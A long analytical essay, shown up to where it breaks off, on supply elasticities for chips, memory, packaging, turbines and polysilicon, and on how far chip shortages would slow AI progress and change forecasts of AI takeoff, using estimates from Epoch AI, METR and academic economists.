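The chip shortage that followed the pandemic started when carmakers underestimated demand and cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020. Chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, so the factories were almost full when car sales recovered. The average wait for a chip roughly doubled, to about half a year, while TSMC raised its prices by only 10 to 20 per cent. A new factory takes years to build, so much of the relief came from lower demand. People bought fewer PCs and phones from mid-2022,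 and customers cancelled duplicate orders.

### How fast supply grew when a government paid

The American aircraft industry in the Second World War gives a rough upper bound on how quickly supply can grow. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. The government financed most of the new plants, promised to buy what they made and stopped private car production in early 1942, which freed workers, steel and machine tools.

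New plants still took years to reach full output. Ford broke ground on its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Most of the early growth in wartime production came from converting existing factories and adding shifts.

TSMC's packaging growth looks unusually fast by comparison. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, close to the 2.5-fold and 1.8-fold growth in aircraft output in 1942 and 1943. But packaging was a much smaller industry to begin with, and expanding it did not require converting a tenth of the economy.

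### How economists separate supply from demand

Dividing the rise in output by the rise in price gives the supply elasticity only if producers' own costs and capacity stayed the same. Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello (2019), in *Oil price elasticities and oil price fluctuations*, show that this method can be badly misleading for oil, where unexpected monthly changes in price and output are uncorrelated. With the same data, assuming that supply doesn't respond to price gives a demand elasticity of about 1, while assuming a demand elasticity of 0.05 gives a supply elasticity close to 0.5.

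To measure how supply responds to price, economists look for events that raise the price a producer receives without affecting its ability to produce. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the price of oil rose by 45.3 per cent in a month. Producers other than Iraq and Kuwait raised output by 1.17 per cent, which implies a supply elasticity of 0.026. But the United Arab Emirates had also cut production, apparently because Iraq had threatened it. Excluding the Emirates, the other producers raised output by 1.97 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.043.

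Since one event can mislead, Caldara and colleagues collected 29 large monthly drops in output across 21 countries between 1985 and 2015. They read trade reports from the time to find out why each drop happened. Twelve were mostly deliberate cuts meant to support the price, so the researchers discarded them. The other 17 came from wars, political crises, hurricanes, an earthquake and a strike. Let *z* be the oil that other countries lost in a month, *p* the percentage change in price and *q* the percentage change in one country's output. In its simplest form the estimate is then

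supply elasticity = cov(*q*, *z*) ÷ cov(*p*, *z*),

where "cov" (covariance) measures how closely two things move together. For example, suppose the price is on average 10 per cent higher than usual in months when other countries lose oil, and Norway's output is 0.8 per cent higher. Norway's elasticity would be 0.08. To Norway, the loss of Iraqi oil is the same as a jump in demand for its own.

Caldara and colleagues found an average supply elasticity of 0.08 within a month, and 0.10 using a model of the whole oil market. The response was larger in OPEC countries, especially Saudi Arabia, which keep wells in reserve. Kilian argues in *Understanding the Estimation of Oil Demand and Oil Supply Elasticities* that the one-month figure is close to zero. The difference matters a great deal for explaining oil prices, but under either estimate a sudden price rise brings almost no extra oil within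 a month.

Oil producers respond to higher prices mainly by drilling new wells. Newell and Prest (2019), in *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, split American production into drilling a well, preparing it to produce and pumping the oil, and found that drilling responds most to price. A 10 per cent higher price leads to 13 per cent more conventional wells and 16 per cent more shale wells. Because wells become less productive as prices rise, the same price increase raises supply by less, about 11 per cent for conventional oil and 12 per cent for shale.

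In percentage terms, shale oil supply responds only slightly more to price than conventional supply does, but a new shale well initially produces about ten times as much as a conventional one, so the response in barrels is much larger. Natural gas shows the same pattern. *Trophy Hunting vs Manufacturing Energy*, by Newell, Prest and Vissing, found a long-run drilling elasticity of 0.7 for both shale and conventional gas wells, and little response from wells already producing.

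Shale still did little to make world oil supply flexible, according to *Much ado about nothing* (2019), a European Central Bank paper. It estimates shifts in oil demand, then measures how output responds to the price changes they cause. American shale was only about 6 per cent of world crude output in 2017, so a supply elasticity of 1.2 there adds only about 0.07 to the world's.

Germany's solar subsidy also raised demand for polysilicon for reasons unrelated to the cost of making it, so polysilicon is a fairly clean test of how supply responds to price. Between 2004 and the end of 2007, capacity was due to grow by 42 per cent while contract prices rose two- to threefold, which implies a supply elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 over three years. With the same contract prices, the fivefold growth to 2010 implies an elasticity of 1.3 to 1.9 over six years. Both estimates are rough because the spot price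 was far higher than the contract price and Chinese local governments subsidised many of the later plants.

### What made supply fast or slow

**Standard, modular products** did the most to speed up supply. A shale company drills many similar wells one at a time and can stop after any of them. Solar cell makers could buy a complete production line and start it up relatively quickly. A polysilicon plant, which is a large chemical works, took about three years to engineer, build and start up, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*. As a result, the number of cell factories grew faster than the supply of silicon they needed. Similarly, chip packaging lines can now be added faster than memory factories.

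**The number of producers** affects how quickly supply responds because a large producer lowers its own price when it expands. Suppose three equal companies supply a market where the demand elasticity is 0.5. If one of them raises output by 10 per cent, total supply grows by 3.3 per cent and the price falls by about 6.7 per cent, so the company's revenue rises by less than 3 per cent. If there were 60 equal companies, the same expansion would raise the company's revenue by nearly 10 per cent. Three companies make nearly all HBM, and three dominate large gas turbines. The world had 11 polysilicon plants in 2004 and 61 in 2010.

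New producers added useful supply only once their product was good enough. In 2006 the head of a Swiss wafer company said of the silicon Chinese makers were producing, "We cannot use this material." Dozens of projects failed, many of them in India, Russia, Europe and the United States. An HBM maker that needs Nvidia's approval faces a similar but harder test.

Permits and sites partly explain why supply responded faster in some places than in others. Chinese local governments competed for polysilicon plants by offering free land, lower taxes and cheap electricity, according to Bernreuter's *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (2024). American gas developers in the 1990s could connect to a pipeline network that was already expanding, whereas some of today's on-site gas plants for data centres are waiting for pipelines that lack permits.

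Finally, how much makers built depended on whether they believed demand would last, even where they had the land, money and technology.

### Why turbine and memory makers expand cautiously

Suppose a new factory would earn $15 billion over its life if demand lasts and lose $10 billion if it collapses. Building pays on average only if the chance of lasting demand is above

10 ÷ (15 + 10) = 40 per cent.

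A company that has been through a collapse will estimate that chance to be lower than its customers do. If customers make a non-refundable payment of $5 billion, the possible loss halves and the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

Polysilicon makers had expanded for a chip boom in the late 1990s and then faced two slumps, in 1998 and 2000. They refused to expand for solar companies without firm commitments, and solar companies saw no reason to prepay while spot prices were low. Rising prices forced solar companies to prepay in 2005. By mid-2006 Wacker, a German maker, planned to expand from 5,500 tonnes to 14,500 by the end of 2009, and its American rival Hemlock from 7,700 to 19,500. The new plants opened just as the market crashed.

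Turbine makers give the same reason today. In early 2025 Tim Holt, a Siemens Energy board member, said that the makers had all been through "at least two recent boom and bust cycles" (McDonnell, 2025, *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom*). Bill Newsom, who ran Mitsubishi's American turbine business, expected technology companies to cancel some of the orders they were placing to hold a spot in the queue. He planned to raise output by about 30 per cent, not enough to meet demand, and said long-term supply contracts would make a bigger expansion easier to justify to shareholders.

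Gas turbine makers have since become more willing to expand. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* reports that Mitsubishi now plans to double its capacity through 2028, that Siemens Energy is investing $1 billion, and that GE Vernova is going from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects expansion plans to increase industry capacity by only about 30 per cent by 2030. The figures may differ because the two accounts use different starting years or because smaller makers are adding less.

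Gas turbine makers are expanding slowly compared with their orders. They took over 100 gigawatts of orders worldwide in 2025, a total exceeded only at the peak of the earlier boom. GE Vernova's backlog reached 116 gigawatts in August 2026, with deliveries running into 2031, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.

Memory makers learned a more recent lesson from their losses in 2023. Both they and the turbine makers should be reassured that today's largest buyers have far more money than the independent power companies of 2001, many of which depended on lenders. Smaller cloud companies, however, still borrow in much the same way.

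### Where AI components fall on the scale

The table compares the estimates for AI components with the historical ones. For turbines, it combines Luckow's 30 per cent with a threefold price rise over a few years, a figure that McDonnell attributes to the chief executive of NextEra, a large American power company.

| Product | Time allowed for supply to respond | Supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil from existing producers | One month | 0.08–0.10 |
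| Ordinary memory, 2025–26 | One year | about 0.07 |
| Gas turbines, plans to 2030 | About five years | about 0.3 |
| Polysilicon, 2004–07 | Three years | 0.3–0.5 |
| US shale oil | Long enough to drill new wells | about 1.2 |
| Polysilicon, 2004–10 | Six years | 1.3–1.9 |
| CoWoS packaging | One to two years | 1.4–2.1, very uncertain |

HBM's supply response probably falls between those of ordinary memory and packaging, because makers can switch wafers to HBM from other memory. But HBM is sold on annual contracts, so there is no useful price for calculating an elasticity. The supply response for transformers is probably close to that for turbines, since transformer makers have also expanded slowly.

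The order in the table is more reliable than the numbers, which come from different methods. Packaging responded faster than memory on any reading of the evidence, and every product responded more over longer periods. Only the one-month oil estimates use events that researchers checked one by one. Newell and Prest estimated the shale figure from data on individual wells. The other figures divide a change in output by a change in price and have all the faults of that calculation. The packaging figure also assumes a price rise that TSMC was only considering.

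A list of famous cases also overstates how often gluts follow shortages, because people remember booms that ended in a crash. Demand for AI compute is also growing unusually fast for peacetime. Solar cell production, which drove the polysilicon shortage, rose by 40 to 80 per cent a year, while sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If demand for memory keeps growing at close to that rate, a supply elasticity that would have ended an oil shortage within a few years will not end the memory shortage.

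### From shortage to glut

Economists use the term "pork cycle" for markets that swing between shortage and glut. The name comes from pig farmers, who all bred more pigs when prices were high and then sold them together a year or two later. Between 1981 and 2004, polysilicon prices took seven to eight years to move from peak to trough or from trough to peak. Companies usually finish a half-built plant even if prices fall, because stopping would waste the money already spent.

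The polysilicon cycle has since repeated. Bernreuter's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market* traces the price from a low of $6.75 a kilogram in June 2020 to $39 in August 2022. By then, new plants in China took only about two years to build, and makers kept starting them after China's trade body warned of overcapacity in March 2022. By April 2024, prices in China had reached new lows. Companies may now close so many plants that the market runs short again by 2028, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025).

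A glut hurts producers and their lenders more than it hurts buyers. Solar cell production doubled in 2010, after silicon became cheap, although buyers were also rushing to install panels before Germany cut its subsidies. The American gas plants that stood idle in 2003 ran more in later years, when shale drilling made their fuel cheap.

The effect of cheaper memory on AI would depend largely on why the price fell. Several new memory plants should start production in 2027 and 2028. If they opened while demand was still strong, memory would get cheaper and the same budgets would buy more compute. If AI revenue disappointed first, the price would fall just as far, but cloud companies would be cancelling orders and few buyers would want the extra chips. Transformers and power plants would keep most of their value through such a slump, but unsold AI chips would not, because newer chips do more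 work for the same money.

In either case, memory makers would probably cut investment again, as they did in 2019 and 2023. A company that still wanted chips could then buy memory cheaply for a year or two, but the factories needed to supply it three years later would not be under construction.

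## How much does AI progress depend on more computing power?

A chip shortage slows AI progress only as far as progress depends on having more chips. AI developers use compute to do final training runs, which produce the models they release, to run experiments, and to run finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference. The experiments include testing ideas in smaller runs, generating training data and sometimes producing whole models that the developers never release.

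Final training runs take up a surprisingly small share of AI developers' research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final runs from the number of operations in each run, the speed of the chips, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

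| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Still, a company with OpenAI's split could lose a tenth of its research compute and finish every planned final run by cutting its experiments by a ninth. Whether its later models would be worse depends on what its researchers would have learned from the missing experiments.

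### Dividing progress between chips and algorithms

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so

growth in effective compute = growth in hardware × growth from algorithms.

The equation is true by definition, because researchers define algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The two factors are hard to measure, however.

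Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. GPT-4.5 gets about 2.1 on this scale and GPT-5 about 2.65, and the best models have gained roughly 0.55 a year. The researchers then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the small and large models in each family with the same methods and data. The average was 0.168, so doubling the training compute adds about 0.12 to capability. Among the best models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

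Algorithms accounted for 0.3 of the yearly gain of 0.55, or 54 per cent. The remaining 0.25 requires training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. This matches the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in the largest training runs, although there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the best models would gain 0.45 a year instead of 0.55. Each year of slower growth would put them about two months further behind where they would otherwise be. If training compute did not grow, they would still gain 0.3 a year.

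These numbers depend heavily on *k*, which differs a lot between the three Llama families. The Llama 2 models imply that algorithms cut the compute needed fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold. The full range is from no improvement to 50-fold. The central estimates of the share of progress due to algorithms vary less, from 47 to 73 per cent across the families.

Chips and algorithms are also harder to separate than the equation suggests, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A company that could not get enough chips would therefore also lose some of the gain from better algorithms.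 Davidson thinks this effect is small over the few months between measurements of algorithmic progress, but it would have more time to add up in a shortage that lasted for years.

Some software work also gets counted as hardware progress. Engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training runs use more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if the engineers succeed, the company appears to have more compute.

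### Progress sped up while compute growth slowed

AI progress seems to have sped up after 2023 even as growth in sales of new AI compute slowed, which suggests that capability does not closely follow the world's supply of chips. Those sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 a year in capability before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. This result is weak on its own, because their method also finds accelerations in 38 per cent of simulated datasets that have none. But Epoch AI also finds faster improvement since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

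Progress has also sped up in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's prediction error is called the loss, and OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This does not show that better algorithms were responsible. More compute also lowers the loss, and one company can enlarge its training runs much faster than the world's chip supply grows.

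Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks.

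An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At a quarter of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 110 million chip-hours, or around $225 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to finish such a run in under five days, so a chip shortage would hardly delay it. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if most compute is used for experiments.

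Kaplan's statement is compatible with much larger training runs for a few models and with continued growth in ordinary runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train Mythos, one of its most capable models. In early 2025 Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). At $2 an hour, $30 million buys about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so later models could have been seven times as large and still used fewer than 10²⁶.

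### Do better algorithms need more experiments?

A chip shortage will barely slow algorithmic progress if researchers find better methods mostly by thinking. If they have to test each idea on thousands of chips, the shortage will slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of computing power.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is the percentage by which a company's compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can make up much of the loss by hiring. If it is below 1 they are complements, and extra researchers without extra chips soon have little to do. In the usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs,

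research effort = (½ × compute^*r* + ½ × labour^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*.

The table uses this formula to show how much research effort a lab loses when its compute is halved.

| *σ* | Loss with today's research labour | Loss with ten times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | 11% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The first three rows have similar values with today's labour. The values differ more as labour becomes plentiful, which could happen if AI takes over much of the research.

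In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed each lab chose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips, and measured how that mix changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

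A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current AI model, so the number of such experiments a lab can run matters, rather than its total compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labs need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions.

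An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. A lab keeps 100 researchers on constant pay while computing becomes four times cheaper. It buys 16 times as much research compute, and its final training runs also become 16 times larger. Labour is now four times more expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen by a factor of 16, or 4², so *σ* is 2 when calculated from raw compute. But a full-size experiment now needs 16 times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs four times as much, and the lab can run only as many as before. Because the number of experiments did not change despite the higher price, *σ* is 0 when calculated from experiments.

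Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first estimate, but they point out that if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. The second estimate has a more serious weakness, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This means a lab can run the same number of full-size experiments every year, which pushes the estimate towards zero. They warn that it could be badly wrong.

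The ratio of one third came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments and other research that year as for final runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of *σ*, but a change in the ratio over the decade would. Wages are uncertain too, because Whitfill and Wu estimated many of them from job advertisements and salary websites. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down how the company allocates compute. A series of such figures from several labs would allow a much better test.

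### AI researchers also need chips

Whitfill and Wu could assume that people did all the research because their data end in 2024, but that assumption no longer holds. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week examination that covered internal models, staffing and training compute. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and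 fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments as well, and that compute deserves part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

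software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research labour and compute both doubled, progress would double, and compute would account for 45 per cent of the gain. On this view, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. The formula assumes that *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, equals 1, so halving research compute alone would slow software progress by 27 per cent. *My picture of the present in AI* also estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments.

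Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Recent economic models don't settle how much AI progress depends on more computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model shortages of compute for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training, experiments and running AI systems that do research as separate activities that could run short of compute.

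The last of these affects how to read the table above. Human researchers can keep working when chips are late, but AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. If AI did all the research, a lab that lost half its chips would lose half its researchers as well as half its experiments, so its research effort would fall by half whatever the value of *σ*.

### China has a seventh of America's compute

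China offers something close to a natural experiment. American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market since October 2022, so Chinese developers have less compute for reasons that have little to do with demand. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

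Chinese models are only months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at cybersecurity tasks and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a gap of about this size. A 7.2-fold shortage of compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 7.2 = 0.33, which the best models gain in about seven months. If hardware were the only source of progress, and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the lag would be about 16 months. The agreement is partly luck, because the 7.2 figure covers each country's total compute, not just its training runs, the lag covers only one skill, and American companies have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones.

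China's compute gap is also smaller than the national totals suggest. Trade data suggest that about $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, or between 100,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents depending on the model. If China's 10 per cent share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 excludes smuggled chips, they would add about 5 to 12 per cent to its 2 million. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. This is harder to trace than smuggling because no chip crosses a border, and the compute counts towards the country where the data centre is located.

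Learning from American models matters more. Developers can read published research, copy methods that others have shown to work, or train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax also spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it could skip some experiments. But without its video model, MiniMax's share could be as low as 12 per cent, and Z.ai's share is also close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu therefore call the evidence inconclusive.

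In a separate analysis of whether labs with little compute can keep up, Epoch AI doubts that copying rivals' methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

The Chinese lag therefore shows how much a compute shortage slows a follower. A worldwide shortage of memory or packaging would also slow the leaders, who have nobody ahead of them to copy. If algorithmic progress needs many large experiments, such a shortage would delay AI by more than the Chinese lag suggests.

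### A shortage reaches users before it reaches models

A company short of chips can choose which of the three uses to cut. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, with 50 serving customers, 45 running experiments and 5 on final runs, and late deliveries leave it with only 90. It can take all 10 missing units from customers, which immediately cuts their service by 20 per cent, or from experiments, which cuts those by 22 per cent.

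With the exponent of 0.45 in Greenblatt's model, that cut slows software progress by about 11 per cent. Algorithms account for roughly half of capability growth, so overall progress slows by about 6 per cent. After a year, the company's models would be about three weeks late. The split of compute is hypothetical, but the first choice harms users immediately and substantially, while the second sets capability back slightly and gradually.

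Anthropic's record in 2026 fits the first choice. It limited its customers' use in the spring, and by the autumn METR found that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Nobody knows how fast it would have improved them with more chips.

A company that keeps turning customers away will eventually harm its research, because the lost revenue would have paid for its next batch of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and lose customers to rivals if they buy too little. A shortage can also influence which models a company builds, because a larger model usually needs more compute for every answer.

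Frontier AI companies' revenue has so far grown much faster than the supply of chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. This growth helped the leading companies take compute from others. Once they use most of the world's supply, their compute can grow only as fast as that supply grows.

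Even then, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall". If spending on chips stopped rising, companies would still keep adding chips for years, each new generation of chips would do more work for the same money, and researchers could keep improving their methods with the compute they had.

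## How much would supply limits change forecasts of AI takeoff?

Forecasts of takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, depend heavily on how much algorithmic progress requires more chips. Suppose hardware growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year. A milestone otherwise three years away would be delayed by seven months if algorithms kept improving at their current pace, and by almost three years if they slowed in proportion. If the takeoff lasted only months, factories could add few chips in that time, so its speed would depend on the chips already installed.

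### How forecasting models treat chip supply

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. Davidson's best guess was that training the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Three things multiply together to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

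software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Spending on one training run can grow very fast while the run uses a small share of the world's chips. Once that share stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the whole industry. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out any help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later, so closing the 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. When simulations let AI automate some of the research and varied the uncertain inputs, the median was three years. The gap took less than 0.8 years to close in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

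Growth has since been faster than Davidson expected. If each year hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and closes a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years, even if AI does not speed up the research.

In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), scarcity raises the price of compute. Let *u* be a year's purchases of compute as a multiple of the existing stock. Compared with the price of a small order, the average cost of each unit is then

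((*au* + 1)^*χ* − 1) ÷ (*χau*),

where *a* and *χ* set how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI uses values of *χ* above 2, partly because chip factories take so long to build. With *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, buying 0.6 times the existing stock in a year costs 1.7 times the normal price per unit, and buying 1.5 times the stock costs 3.25 times. Buying 2.5 times as much compute therefore costs 4.7 times as much money.

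In the GATE model, a buyer with enough money can always get more chips, but real buyers have sometimes found that no more were available at any price. The model also implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI straight away. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls this result dubious and points out that GATE does not explicitly model the years that construction takes.

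The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses a projection of the leading company's compute in its model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the model's date for superhuman coding from January 2027 to December 2031, using one team member's median settings. Slower projected growth in compute and research staff accounted for about one year of this five-year shift, and counting the compute used for experiments as an input to software progress added about another. Most of the rest came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

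In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project still used its compute projection from December 2025, which doesn't account for this year's price rises or increased spending. Brendan Halstead, a team member, now expects more investment than the projection assumes. But higher component prices account for about half of this year's increase in the four largest cloud companies' spending plans, so updating the model would add less compute than the new budgets suggest.

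The same update estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. A lack of chips does not explain the lag, since compute has grown faster than the scenario projected.

### What has happened since Epoch's 2024 study

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that shortages of chips and energy are unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at their current pace of about fivefold a year before 2030, provided investment continues. Its summary gives 125-fold growth by 2030, which is three years at that pace, while its main text gives about 3,000-fold, which is five years.

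Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a chip factory takes three to five years to build, but argue that a leading company can keep growing by taking a larger share of existing chips. They cite an estimate that one company owns 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data centre AI chips at any time. They also think American power projects can support training runs of around 10 gigawatts. These conclusions apply to the largest training runs, not to the supply of AI for customers.

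Epoch AI's 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated that by 2030 chipmakers could support a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Continuing the existing trend would require only 10,000 times GPT-4's compute.

The largest site has kept pace with that trend so far. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents planned for Colossus 2 would do about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at a quarter of peak speed, or 100 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ needed to train GPT-4. Reaching 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by the end of 2030 would take another 100-fold increase in four years, or 3.2-fold a year. The single-site record in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* has been growing slightly faster than that.

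The announced sites would raise the record more slowly, by about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a single site at the end of 2030 could run about 2,300 times GPT-4's compute in 90 days, so a developer would have to link several sites or train for longer to stay on the trend.

Training runs are much smaller than the sites allow. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than five times GPT-4's compute, and Greenblatt guesses that Mythos used about 50 times. The 2024 study has therefore been right that chip production would not stop larger runs, but companies have mostly used their extra chips for experiments and serving customers.

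In 2025 Epoch AI was more pessimistic about the total compute that one company can gather. It argued that investors will not fund a thousandfold expansion at once because they want to see what each stage earns before funding the next. Larger stages also take longer to deliver, and Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

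Much of that delay depends on assuming that the waits accumulate from stage to stage. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would delay the date by less than two years. The slowdown had not started by 2026, when OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute, though some of the increase paid for higher prices.

### Slower hardware, with and without slower algorithms

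At today's 15-fold annual growth, a milestone three years away requires 15³ = 3,375 times as much effective compute as now. If hardware growth falls to 1.6-fold and algorithms still improve sixfold, effective compute grows 1.6 × 6 = 9.6-fold a year, and

time = ln 3,375 ÷ ln 9.6 = 3.6 years.

For the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model in which algorithms cannot outrun compute. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *E* the compute used for experiments. The percentage growth of *A* is proportional to

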